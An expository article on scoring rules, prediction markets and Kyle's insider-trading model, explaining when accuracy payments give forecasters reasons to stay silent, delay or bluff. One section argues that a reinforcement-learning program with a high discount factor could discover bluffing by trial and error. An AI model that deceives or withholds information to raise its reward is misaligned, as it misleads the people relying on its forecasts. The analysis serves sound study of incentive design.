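# When accuracy rewards teach agents to withhold or time the release of information

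## How can paying for accuracy give an agent a reason to keep quiet?

Organisations that want good forecasts often pay for accuracy. Weather services score their forecasters against the weather that follows. Companies let employees bet on whether a product will launch on time, and investors compare stock analysts' earnings estimates with the earnings that firms later announce. In each case, the reward is meant to get people to share information that others lack.

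Statisticians and economists have designed payment rules under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. This guarantee covers one report at a time. If other people can read the first report and act on it, a forecaster who will report again may earn more in total by staying silent, waiting or misleading them. The same is true of a computer program trained or paid according to its accuracy, so "agent" here means any person or program rewarded for forecasting.

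### Paying for a single forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns an agent's reported probability forecast $r$ and the eventual outcome $x$ into a payment $S(r,x)$. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if an agent who believes $p$ maximizes its expected payment by reporting $p$. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. They credit the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and trace the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

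Two strictly proper rules turn up constantly. Take an event that either happens ($x=1$) or does not ($x=0$), and let $r$ be the reported probability that it happens. Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, writes the rules as

$$\text{Brier (quadratic):}\quad S(r,x)=1-(x-r)^2$$

$$\text{logarithmic:}\quad S(r,x)=x\log r+(1-x)\log(1-r)$$

The first carries the name of Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Good introduced the second. For the Brier rule, one line of algebra shows why truth is the best single report. An agent who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $r$ expects

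$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2]\;=\;1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r=p$. An agent who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.75 from reporting 0.9. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from misreporting is the relative entropy between belief and report. Relative entropy measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they match. Both results assume that the agent cares about its average payment and not about risk.

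### Paying for an improvement on the current forecast

Scoring each forecaster separately has drawbacks when there are many of them. The sponsor ends up with a pile of different numbers and no good way to merge them, and pays again and again for the same piece of information if several people hold it. The economist Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market scoring rule instead. There is one current forecast, which anyone may replace at any time, and whoever replaces it receives

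$$S(r_{\text{new}},x)-S(r_{\text{old}},x).$$

Suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and a trader who believes 0.7 moves it there. Under the Brier rule, the trader gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it does not, an expected gain of 0.04 at the trader's own probability. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor owes only the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, however many people trade. The version based on the logarithmic score (LMSR) has become the usual design for automated prediction markets.

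Subtracting the old forecast's score does not weaken the incentive to report honestly in a single trade. The trader cannot change the old forecast, so the best new report is the same as under the plain scoring rule.

The formula does not need a market. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) applies it to any setting in which a current prediction exists and the sponsor pays a forecaster for the difference the new one makes. An analyst whose bonus depends on how far their score exceeds that of the published consensus is in this position, and so is a forecasting program whose developer rewards it for its margin over a market price. The pay has to be a plain difference, though. Weather forecasters often use a "skill score", which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that ratios of this kind are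 generally not proper even when the underlying score is. (For the Brier version, the gain from shading one's forecasts fades as their number grows.)

### Where the guarantee stops

The argument for honesty assumed that the trader can't influence the old forecast. That holds for the present trade, but the trader's first report can influence the old forecast for their next trade, because other people will have set that forecast in response to the report.

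*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes market scoring rules as "myopically incentive compatible", meaning that honesty is the best policy for an agent that considers only the payment for its current report. Honesty is also the best policy for an agent making its last trade. A forward-looking agent also has to consider how its current report could affect its later payments.

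The smallest case with a later payment has two traders and three moves. Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again, and each starts with a private signal, meaning a piece of information that the other lacks. Call the starting forecast $c$, Alice's first report $a$, Bob's report $b$ and Alice's final report $f$. Their payments are

$$\text{Alice: } [S(a,x)-S(c,x)]+[S(f,x)-S(b,x)]\qquad \text{Bob: } S(b,x)-S(a,x).$$

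Added together these come to $S(f,x)-S(c,x)$. The computer scientist Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, points out that this total does not depend on what Alice said first. By her last move she knows her own signal and has worked out Bob's from his report, so she ends at the same $f$ either way. The two of them are dividing a fixed sum, and Alice does best with whichever first report leaves Bob the least to earn. (Ban assumes here that Bob is honest and takes Alice's report at face value.)

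An honest first report cuts Bob's pay by improving the forecast he has to beat, but it also raises his pay by giving him information he can combine with his own signal. Which effect is larger depends on whether the two signals are informational substitutes, each worth less once the other is known, or complements, each worth more.

### An expert with something to say on Sunday

Ban gives an example in which the second effect clearly outweighs the first. A market scoring rule pays for predictions of some quantity $x$. Each signal about $x$ equals $x+\epsilon$ or $x-\epsilon$, with equal chance and independently of the others. Two different signals together reveal $x$, which lies exactly halfway between them, but one signal alone does not. If $x$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 4, somebody who has seen only 104 cannot tell whether $x$ is higher or lower than that, while somebody who has seen both 104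 and 96 knows that $x$ is 100.

An expert gets a private signal on Sunday. The public gets a signal on Monday, the expert gets another private one on Tuesday, and the true value comes out on Wednesday. Should the expert reveal the first signal on Sunday?

Suppose the expert is honest. There is a 50% chance that Monday's signal differs from Sunday's, in which case everyone knows $x$ on Monday and the expert has no new information to be paid for. If Monday's signal is the same, there is a 50% chance that Tuesday's is different. So the honest expert can announce the exact answer on Tuesday only 25% of the time.

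Now suppose the expert says nothing. On Monday the public has a single signal and cannot work out $x$. By Tuesday the expert has seen three signals, and there is a 75% chance that they are not all alike. If they are not, the expert announces $x$ and collects the whole reward.

The answer has a 75% chance of being out by Tuesday under either plan. Staying silent triples the expert's chance of being the one to announce it, but in half of all cases the public waits until Tuesday for an answer it could have had on Monday.

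By staying silent, the expert gives up the payment for Sunday's report, which would have improved the forecast without settling it. Ban argues that this loss is worth taking under the logarithmic rule, because that rule puts no limit on the reward for naming a continuous quantity exactly. Any other rule that rewards exact predictions sufficiently more than inexact ones gives the same result. The example is extreme, since two signals rarely settle a real question outright, but the expert gains just by waiting two days, without lying or deceiving anyone.

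### Silence, delay, half-measures and bluffs

*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers (Chen, Reeves and colleagues), distinguishes lying about one's information from withholding it. It counts delaying a trade, not trading at all, and moving the price only part of the way towards one's belief as withholding. Together with bluffing, these make four departures from prompt honesty, and each sacrifices a different amount of immediate reward. The table compares them under the Brier rule for the trader from before, who believes 0.7 when the current forecast is 0.5.

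| What the trader does | Forecast afterwards | Expected payment for this move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports honestly | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Trades part of the way | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Stays silent or delays | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bluffs | 0.4 | −0.05 |

A trader who moves the forecast only halfway to their own estimate still earns three quarters of the payment, so holding back a little loses little. Delay looks the same as permanent silence at first, but a trader who delays can still collect the 0.04 later if nobody else has moved the forecast in the meantime. Permanent silence forfeits that payment, so under a market scoring rule it makes sense only if the same knowledge will pay somewhere else, for instance on a later question. In other market designs, silence can pay within a single market. Chen and colleagues found that in a dynamic parimutuel market, where those who backed the right outcome share the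 pool of bets, traders may stay out altogether when they expect much better-informed traders to follow.

Bluffing is the only one of the four with an expected payment below zero, and it works only if another agent believes the false signal. In Conitzer's example, agent 1 sees a bit $x$, agent 2 sees a bit $y$ (each is 0 or 1), and the market predicts whether the two match. The bit $x$ is a fair coin flip, while $y$ is 1 with probability 0.51. An honest agent 1 who sees a 1 raises the price from 0.5 to 0.51. Agent 2 infers $x$ from this and moves the price to the correct extreme. If agent 1 instead lowers the price to 0.49, agent 2 infers the wrong $x$ and moves the price to the wrong extreme, which agent 1 then corrects. Under the Brier rule, the false first move earns agent 1 0.0004 less in expectation than the honest one, but the correction earns a full point.

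That very large return depends on agent 2 being naive. If agent 2 knew that agent 1 always reversed its trades, it could learn as much from the reversed trades as from honest ones. When traders understand each other's strategies, a bluff can survive only if it is random, with the trader sometimes honest and sometimes not, as Chen and colleagues note in the 2009 paper. A trader who stays silent doesn't need to randomize, because there is no trade for others to distrust.

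### When the motive exists

An agent paid for accuracy has a reason to withhold or mislead when three conditions hold together:

1. The agent collects another payment later, on the same question or on another to which the same knowledge applies.
2. Others can learn from its report before then.
3. Their learning lowers that later payment.

Without the first condition, every report is a last report, and a proper rule makes honesty best. The second condition fails if reports stay sealed until the final payment, because nobody can use them against the agent. The third fails when the others are about to find out anyway. Ban remarks that hiding or distorting information makes sense only until they do. If all traders hold the same information from the start, the incentive reverses and they race to report first.

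Together, the three conditions give the agent a motive to keep quiet, but the strength of that motive depends on how the later gain compares with the payment it gives up now.

Ban's main practical case is the forecasting of company earnings. Dozens of analysts may cover a large firm, and all of them can see the consensus. Each typically revises their estimate several times, and these revisions can start years before the announcement and continue until days before it. If analysts were paid according to how much more accurate they were than the consensus, the first two conditions would clearly hold. Whether the third held would depend on the news. Ban expects the most scope for deception just after a shock such as an earnings warning, when all the analysts suddenly hold closely related information that the consensus does not yet reflect.

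### How an agent could find this out by itself

The expert in Ban's example reasons it all through in advance. A program need not. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever brought more. Sutton and Barto, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the field, stress that nobody tells the learner which actions to take. It finds them by trying, and an action may affect later rewards as well as the next one. What the learner maximises is the return, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

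$$G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The same text gives the example of a drone with a low battery. It can hover over a crowd of users and earn a high reward now, or fly off to recharge, earning less for a while but perhaps more overall. A learner with a high enough $\gamma$ should learn to recharge without being told to. An agent that keeps quiet on Sunday likewise gives up reward now for possibly more later.

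The guarantee for proper scoring rules covers agents with $\gamma=0$, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls "completely myopic". In Conitzer's example, with one time step between agent 1's two trades, honesty gains 0.0001 immediately and nothing later, while the bluff loses 0.0003 immediately and later gains $\gamma$ after discounting. The bluff therefore has the higher return for any $\gamma$ above 0.0004. Designers choose $\gamma$, and those who want a program to plan ahead set it close to 1. Such a program gets a much higher return from bluffing, provided that it discovers the bluff by trial and error and the other trader keeps believing it.

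## When does it pay to reveal at once, and when to wait?

Conitzer's bluff earns so much because each trader's bit is almost useless alone, but the two together determine the outcome. Often, though, agents' information overlaps. Two journalists with separate sources for the same story know roughly the same thing, so whoever publishes second has little to add. An agent in their position should report at once, even if it values later payments as highly as present ones. Whether it is better to reveal or wait depends on how the agents' signals relate to each other and to the outcome.

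### What an early report earns

Most of what researchers know comes from the three-move game in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice has a private signal $A$ about an event $Y$, and Bob has a private signal $B$. The market uses LMSR and opens at the probability that someone with no private signal would give $Y$.

A trader who moves the price from $r$ to their own belief $q$ expects to earn

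$$q\log_2\frac{q}{r}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-r},$$

which is the relative entropy between the new forecast and the old one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Averaged over the signals that Alice might receive, her expected profit from an honest first report is $I(A;Y)$, the mutual information between her signal and the event. This is the number of bits by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. LMSR therefore pays an honest trader exactly for the information that they add to the price.

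If Alice leaves the price alone, Bob reports first and earns $I(B;Y)$. Alice then infers his signal from his report and adds her own. This earns her $I(A;Y|B)$, the information in $A$ for somebody who already knows $B$. Since both plans divide the same total, she only has to compare $I(A;Y)$ with $I(A;Y|B)$. An identity from information theory shows what the comparison turns on:

$$I(A;Y|B)-I(A;Y)\;=\;I(A;B|Y)-I(A;B).$$

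The left side is Alice's gain from waiting. The right side is the information the two signals share once the outcome is known, minus the information they share before that. Alice cannot lose by waiting if the signals are independent, since $I(A;B)$ is then zero, and she cannot gain by waiting if they are independent given the outcome, since $I(A;B|Y)$ is then zero.

### Two coins

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coin flips, and $Y$ is true exactly when both land heads. The market opens at 0.25, so together they can remove 0.811 bits of uncertainty about $Y$.

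If Alice moves first and reports honestly, she moves the price to 0.5 when she sees heads and to 0 when she sees tails. She earns an average of 0.208 bits with heads and 0.415 with tails, or 0.311 overall, and Bob earns the remaining 0.5. If she waits, Bob earns 0.311 and she earns 0.5. She earns more by waiting because half the time Bob sees heads and moves the price to 0.5. Her coin then determines the outcome, and she earns a full bit by revealing it.

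A lie would earn still more if Bob believed it. Suppose Alice sees tails but moves the price to 0.5, as if she had seen heads. She loses 0.585 bits on this move, whereas an honest move would have gained 0.415. But half the time Bob has heads, concludes that both coins are heads, and moves the price to 1. Alice knows that $Y$ is false and moves the price back to 0. A forecast that gave the true outcome no chance has a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so her gain from correcting it is unlimited. Even in a market that kept all prices between 0.01 and 0.99, the lie would earn about 2.7 bits on average.

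So honesty is not an equilibrium here. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) Neither is lying every time, because Bob would stop believing it. Chen and colleagues solved a restricted version of this market in which Alice must either report honestly or pretend to have heads. With fair coins, she pretends a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this, so when he has heads he raises the price from 0.5 to only 0.75. Alice then averages 0.415 bits, compared with 0.311 from honesty and 0.5 from waiting, which the restricted version doesn't allow. She can't average more than 0.5 if Bob understands her strategy, because any hint about her coin that he reads correctly raises his average profit and lowers hers.

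### Two sources

Now suppose $Y$ is an event with a 50% chance of happening, such as a merger going through. Alice and Bob each have a source who is right 80% of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently.

Alice earns 0.278 bits on average if she reports first, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. If she waits until Bob has reported, she averages only 0.182 bits. Their two sources agree 68% of the time, and in those cases Bob has already moved the price to 0.8 (or 0.2), so Alice can only move it further to 0.94 (or 0.06). The rest of the time the sources disagree, and she moves the price back to 0.5.

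Lying doesn't help Alice here, even if Bob is completely fooled. If her source expects the merger to go through and she moves the price to 0.2, she loses 0.113 bits on average, counting her later correction. Bob's own source will probably contradict the lie and lead him to move the price back to 0.5, so Alice gains less from correcting the price than she lost by lying.

| Alice's average profit, in bits | Reports honestly first | Waits for Bob | Lies to a trusting Bob |
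| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two coins, both must be heads | 0.311 | 0.5 | No limit |
| Two sources, each 80% accurate | 0.278 | 0.182 | −0.113 |

### Why the sources favour honesty

The signals from the two sources are independent given the outcome. Chen and colleagues give another example, a market on whether a batch of products is made from good or poor materials. One product in a hundred breaks in the first month if the materials are good, and one in ten if they are poor. The materials are already fixed, and each customer knows whether their own product broke, which is a separate, noisy sign of the materials' quality.

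For signals of this type, the researchers proved that honest reporting at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium under LMSR. They assumed that every signal changes its holder's belief and that no two signals lead to the same belief. The result holds for any finite number of traders and trades. If the market has no fixed last trade, honest reporting is still the only equilibrium that reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

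The proof rests on a formula for Bob's expected profit. If $a$ is Alice's first report, and Bob knows how she chose it, he earns

$$H(B\,|\,a)-H(B\,|\,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Alice can't affect the second term. The first is the uncertainty about Bob's signal that remains after her report. Because both signals reflect the same outcome, knowing hers makes his easier to predict, and the more of hers she reveals, the less news his report will contain. Full honesty therefore leaves Bob the least and Alice the most.

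With more traders, the same argument applies to any two successive trades by the same trader. We can treat everyone who trades in between as a single Bob who holds all their signals.

### Why independent signals favour delay

An election market is closer to the coin market. Each voter knows their own vote, the votes are arguably independent, and together they decide the result. Chen and colleagues proved that prompt honesty is not an equilibrium under LMSR when signals are independent in this way and at least one trader trades more than once. Their proof requires that each trader's signal always matters, whatever the others hold. The coin market narrowly fails this requirement, because Alice's coin is irrelevant if Bob has tails, so it needed its own calculation.

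In the proof, Bob expects Alice to be honest, but she reports a false signal. The lie lowers her expected score by the relative entropy between her true and pretended forecasts before she knows Bob's signal. Each of these forecasts is an average over the signals Bob might have. When she later corrects the lie, she gains the average, over those signals, of the relative entropy between the true and pretended forecasts given each signal. Relative entropy is convex, so the gain is at least as large as the loss, and under the theorem's condition it is larger.

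This result rules out some behavior without showing what traders will do instead. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), Gao, Zhang and Chen settled that question for markets with a fixed number of trades. In the three-move game with independent signals, Alice waits in every equilibrium. They also had to show that such an equilibrium exists, by finding a way for Bob to respond to unexpected reports that would not tempt Alice to make one.

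Their formula for that response also works for the coins. If Bob has heads and finds the price at $r$, he moves it to $3r/(1+2r)$. If Alice leaves the price at 0.25, he moves it to 0.5, as he should if he has learned nothing from her. If she raises it to 0.5, he moves it to 0.75, treating her move as evidence of heads but not proof. Alice earns the most against this Bob by leaving the price at 0.25, whichever side her coin shows.

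For markets with many traders, Gao and colleagues order the traders by when each makes their last trade. In every equilibrium, each trader after the first reveals nothing until the previous trader in this order has traded for the last time. This result needs a somewhat stricter condition than Chen and colleagues' theorem does, to ensure that traders can infer each other's signals from honest reports.

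### Substitutes and complements

Independence covers only the tidy cases, since real signals are often related both before and after the outcome is known. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, gave a more general account that works for any strictly proper scoring rule. They define the value $V(A)$ of a signal as the expected score of the best forecast that somebody who has seen $A$ can make. Two signals are substitutes if

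$$V(A'\text{ and }B)-V(A')\;\ge\;V(A\text{ and }B)-V(A)$$

whenever $A'$ contains less information than $A$. So $B$ is worth less to somebody who already knows more. With complements the inequality runs the other way. For a commuter wondering about rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither number alone shows whether they are.

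Alice can also reveal part of her signal $A$, or a deliberately noisy version of it, so comparing all of $A$ with nothing isn't enough. Chen and Waggoner therefore call signals "strong" substitutes or complements only if the inequality holds for every such partial version.

If signals are strict strong substitutes, traders rush in every equilibrium, meaning that each reveals everything before the next newcomer gets a turn. A trader does better to reveal everything immediately and make no further trades, because the price will contain more information later, so anything kept back would add less to it.

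If signals are strict, strong complements, traders delay as long as possible, because information they hold back improves the price's accuracy more once others have revealed the signals it combines with. Unlike the result for substitutes, this one relies on perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium that rules out empty threats. A trader who delays depends on the others responding sensibly afterwards, which doesn't matter to one who reveals everything and leaves. Both theorems assume that traders can read one another's honest reports.

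Chen and Waggoner also proved that if signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which everyone rushes. They proved a similar converse for complements and delay. Substitutes and complements are therefore nearly the exact conditions for the best and worst behaviour in these markets.

Chen and Waggoner also apply these results outside markets. In one application, a machine-learning contest, entrants take turns improving a shared model, and each entrant's reward is the resulting reduction in the model's error on test data. In another, a question-and-answer forum, people can post only once but choose when, and they are rewarded in proportion to what their answer adds to the earlier ones. In both settings, people with substitutable information should reveal it early, while people with complementary information should wait.

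### Signals that are partly both

Chen and Waggoner describe signals with two components, which can illustrate the cases in between. Suppose the market is predicting two fair bits, and players announce their signals as well as their forecasts. Alice and Bob both know the first bit. Each also holds a random bit, and the second bit in the market is 1 if their own bits differ and 0 if they match.

If Alice reveals everything, she earns one bit for the first answer and Bob earns one for completing the second. If she reveals nothing, Bob earns the bit for the first answer and she earns the one for completing the second. Her best plan is to give the first answer at once and keep her random bit to herself. Bob then has nothing to add to the forecast, and once he has announced his signal, she completes the second answer too, earning two bits in all. An agent with this kind of information can therefore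 benefit from revealing some of it at once and withholding the rest.

Finding the best partial disclosure is much harder when signals are less neatly divided. In 2018, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck studied a version of the game in which Alice publicly commits in advance to how her first message will depend on her signal. For some scoring rules, and when Alice has few possible signals, they found an efficient way to get as close as desired to her best policy. In *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020), Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues extended the method to more cases and proved that Alice's best policy with commitment is approximately an equilibrium of the ordinary market, where she makes no commitment. Neither team solved the three-move game in general.

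### The scoring rule matters too

The same two signals can be substitutes under one scoring rule and not under another. Chen and Waggoner proved that signals that are independent given the outcome are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic score, but they may not be under the quadratic (Brier) score. With the two 80% sources from before and an event that starts with a 90% chance, Alice earns more by reporting first under the logarithmic score (0.105, compared with 0.085 for waiting) but more by waiting under the Brier score (0.019, compared with 0.015 for reporting first).

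The difference comes from the rare cases in which both sources contradict the strong starting forecast. One negative report lowers the probability only from 0.9 to 0.69, but a second lowers it to 0.36, and the Brier rule gives that second step relatively more weight. When the starting probability is 0.5, the Brier rule favours an early report as well, by 0.09 to 0.042.

For independent signals the choice between these two rules makes no such difference, since they are strong complements under both.

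Ban studied forecasts of a number, such as a company's earnings, instead of a yes-or-no event. Alice and Bob each see the true value plus a normally distributed error, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. Write $k$ for the typical size of Bob's error divided by that of Alice's. If the traders have no useful shared forecast to begin with, prompt honesty is an equilibrium under the logarithmic score exactly when

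$$\rho\le\frac1k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k-\sqrt{k^2+8}}{4}\le\rho\le\frac{k+\sqrt{k^2+8}}{4}.$$

If both are equally accurate, this means any correlation of at least −0.5. If Alice's errors are half the size of Bob's, it means a correlation between about −0.37 and 0.5.

Below the lower limit, the errors are so negatively correlated that one person's estimate tends to be too high when the other's is too low, so the two together pin down the answer far better than either alone. Ban's expert was in a similar position, because the expert's own signal from Sunday and the public's signal from Monday could together reveal the answer. Above the upper limit in the second example, Bob's estimate is useful as evidence of Alice's error rather than of the true value, so the best combined forecast gives it a negative weight. In both situations the signals are complements. Uncorrelated errors always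 allow honesty, whatever the shared starting forecast, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' theorem.

The quadratic score gives a much worse result, because Ban found that with normal signals, prompt honesty is never an equilibrium for someone who will forecast again, whatever the correlation between the signals. The quadratic penalty for a misplaced forecast levels off as the forecast moves further from the outcome, and its maximum is higher for more confident forecasts. If Alice tells a big enough lie, both she and Bob receive nearly their maximum penalties, but Bob's is larger because his forecast combines two signals and is therefore more confident. For some positive correlations, small lies don't help Alice and only a large one does. An agent that tried slight distortions and found that each one lowered its score could wrongly conclude that honesty was best.

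### Right in the end, but when?

A 2012 result by the economist Michael Ostrovsky seems at first to conflict with this. He studied markets with an unlimited number of trades and strategic traders who care only about average profit. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, he found a condition under which the price in every equilibrium converges to the value implied by the traders' combined information.

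The condition is that the security (the asset whose value depends on the event) is separable, meaning that if all traders have the same best estimate of its value, and all know the situation they are in, that estimate must be correct. For example, if two traders each see one of two fair coins, a security that pays out when both are heads is separable, but one that pays out when the coins match is not. With the second security, each trader still thinks the chance of a payout is 50% after seeing one coin, so neither has a reason to trade. The price stays at 0.5 permanently, although the two traders together know the answer. No proper scoring rule can change this, because seeing one coin alone doesn't improve a trader's expected score under any of them.

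For separable securities, the price converges roughly because a market scoring rule can pay out only a limited amount, all of it from the sponsor and none from noise traders. If the price settled on a wrong value, at least one trader would repeatedly have the chance to correct it for an expected profit of at least some fixed size. Those profits would eventually total more than the sponsor could ever pay, so the price can't settle on a wrong value.

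This argument doesn't establish when the correction will happen. Suppose two traders with independent signals take turns in a market that closes after 100 trades. In one equilibrium found by Gao and colleagues, neither moves the price until trade 99. Each then reveals everything, because it is their last trade. The final price is as accurate as if they had been honest from the start, but anyone who consulted the market during the first 98 trades would have seen only the opening price.

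Chen and colleagues showed that when a market has no fixed closing trade and its score isn't discounted over time, no equilibrium with independent signals reveals everything in a finite number of trades. The price can approach the right value without ever reaching it. When Gao and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether these markets always have an equilibrium. Ostrovsky's theorem is useful to a sponsor who needs only the final price, but much less useful to a company that has to decide in March using a market that closes in December.

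### What the traders have to know

All these theorems assume that Alice and Bob know how likely every combination of signals and outcomes is, that each knows the other knows this, and that both know who will trade when. Without this shared prior, Bob couldn't work out Alice's signal from her price, and Alice couldn't tell whether her signal was a substitute for his or a complement.

Real forecasters often lack this knowledge. Ban points out that two people may be relying on the same evidence without realising it, for example because both have read the same paper or asked some of the same acquaintances how they voted. An expert may not even know which part of their own belief is private. Somebody in that position could easily reveal information when they should wait, or wait when they should reveal it at once.

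The theorems also assume that everyone reasons perfectly, and in the coin market Alice's best strategy depends heavily on how Bob reasons. She should lie if he is gullible and wait if he understands her strategy. If he ignores the price and always reports a forecast based on his own coin, she has no reason to hide anything, because she can earn 0.311 bits by reporting honestly at the start and another 0.5 by combining the two coins at the end, which is all 0.811 bits available.

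With the two 80% sources, she should report honestly at once, whichever of the three versions of Bob she faces. It is therefore safer to predict that agents will report honestly at once when their signals are independent given the outcome and the score is logarithmic. The prediction that agents with complementary signals will wait depends much more on their rivals being attentive and sophisticated, and on the agents knowing that they are.

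## How does a trader with inside information spread out its trades?

In a market scoring rule, everyone sees each new forecast and can try to work out what the trader knows. An informed trader can hide more easily in a stock market. Someone who learns that a company is worth more than its share price can buy a few shares at a time, and each purchase looks much like those of people investing their savings.

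In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how a trader with inside information would behave and how quickly the price would reflect that information. Most later theory on the subject is a variation on Kyle's model.

### One round of trading

The model has three kinds of participant. The informed trader knows exactly what an asset will be worth, $v$. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and their combined order $u$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$. The market maker sees only the total order, $y=x+u$, where $x$ is the informed trader's order, and sets one price for everybody. Before any trading, the market maker's estimate of $v$ is $p_0$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$. Both $v$ and $u$ are normally distributed. Competition forces the market maker to set the price at the best estimate of $v$ given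 the total order, so the market maker breaks even on average.

Kyle looked for an equilibrium in which orders and prices follow straight lines:

$$x=\beta(v-p_0),\qquad p=p_0+\lambda y.$$

Here the trading intensity, $\beta$, is how much the informed trader buys for each dollar the asset is underpriced. The price impact, $\lambda$, is how much the price rises for each unit of net buying.

The noise order averages zero, so an informed trader who buys $x$ shares expects to pay $p_0+\lambda x$ per share and to earn $(v-p_0-\lambda x)x$. This profit is largest when $x=(v-p_0)/2\lambda$, so $\beta=1/2\lambda$. The trader stops when its own buying has moved the price halfway to the true value, because buying more would raise the price of every share it buys.

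The market maker has to judge how much of the total order reflects information. With normal distributions, this is a simple regression of $v$ on $y$:

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

Combining the two conditions gives $\beta\sigma_v=\sigma_u$. The informed order is typically as large as the noise order, so half the variance of the total order comes from information. The rest follows:

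$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u},\qquad \text{expected profit}=\frac{\sigma_v\sigma_u}{2},\qquad \text{variance of } v \text{ that remains}=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{2}.$$

If both standard deviations are one, the trading intensity is 1 and the price impact is 0.5. A trader who knows that the asset is worth one dollar more than the opening price buys one unit, pushes the price up by 50 cents on average and expects to earn 50 cents. The trader's average profit over all possible values of the asset is also 50 cents, and the noise traders lose the same amount. Half of the original uncertainty about $v$ remains.

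Doubling the noise doubles the informed trader's orders and profit but leaves the price exactly as informative as before, because the larger orders offset the extra noise. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (Friedrich and Teichmann, 2020) found that two small neural networks, one acting as the informed trader and the other as the market maker, learned this equilibrium by training against each other.

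### Several rounds

Now suppose trading happens in several rounds over a day, with a new noise order in each. A large early order earns more now, but it moves the price closer to the true value, leaving less to earn later. Kyle proved that this market has only one linear equilibrium, which can be calculated backwards from the last round.

When two rounds split the day's noise equally, a myopic trader has a trading intensity of 0.71 in the first round. A forward-looking trader chooses 0.47, a third less, and raises it to 0.85 in the second round, when it has no later profits to protect. The table gives the solutions for both kinds of trader when $\sigma_v$ and the standard deviation of the whole day's noise are both one. In each case, the market maker knows which kind of trader it faces.

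| Rounds in the day | Profit, forward-looking | Uncertainty left at the close | Profit, myopic | Uncertainty left at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.60 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 22% | 0.64 | 6% |
| Continuous trading | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Patience adds little to a trader's profit when there are only two rounds, but it adds more as rounds become more frequent. A myopic trader removes half of the remaining uncertainty in every round, however little noise trading the round contains. With 100 rounds, the price would reflect 99.9% of the trader's information after the first ten, when nine tenths of the day's noise traders had yet to arrive. The myopic trader would earn 0.17 in total, while a forward-looking trader would earn close to 1.

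### Why the information comes out gradually

When trading is continuous, the price impact has to stay constant all day. If it were going to fall, the informed trader could buy heavily while its purchases still moved the price a lot, then sell after the fall without pushing the price down as far. It could make unlimited profit by repeating this on any scale. If the price impact were going to rise, the trader would use all its information before the rise, and the market maker would then have no reason to protect itself against later orders.

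A constant price impact means that information enters the price at a constant rate. All of it must be in by the close, because any remaining gap between price and value is profit that the trader could still have taken. With the day running from $t=0$ to $t=1$, these requirements give

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_u},\qquad \text{variance left at } t=(1-t)\sigma_v^2,\qquad \beta(t)=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v(1-t)},\qquad \text{expected profit}=\sigma_v\sigma_u.$$

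The trader's profit is exactly double that from a single round. Trading intensity, now measured per unit of time, is twice its opening level at midday and ten times that level when a tenth of the day is left.

By Kyle's profit formula, when both standard deviations are one, a trader who starts with a gap of $g$ between value and price expects to earn $g^2/2$ from a single round and $g^2/2+1/2$ from a day of continuous trading. The extra $1/2$ comes from trading against the noise traders, selling when they push the price too high and buying when they push it too low. Even a trader who knows that the opening price is right expects to earn $1/2$ this way over the day, but nothing in a single round.

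In continuous time, the trader doesn't prefer this timetable to others. Kyle's formula gives the same expected profit whether the trader moves the price early or late, as long as the price impact stays constant and the price reaches the true value by the close. But if market makers expected a rush at the opening, the price impact they set would no longer be constant. Only gradual release is consistent with what market makers expect. *Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) extended the model to values that aren't normally distributed and again found that the informed trader has many equally good strategies. When trading takes place in separate rounds, however, Kyle's trader has a single best order in each.

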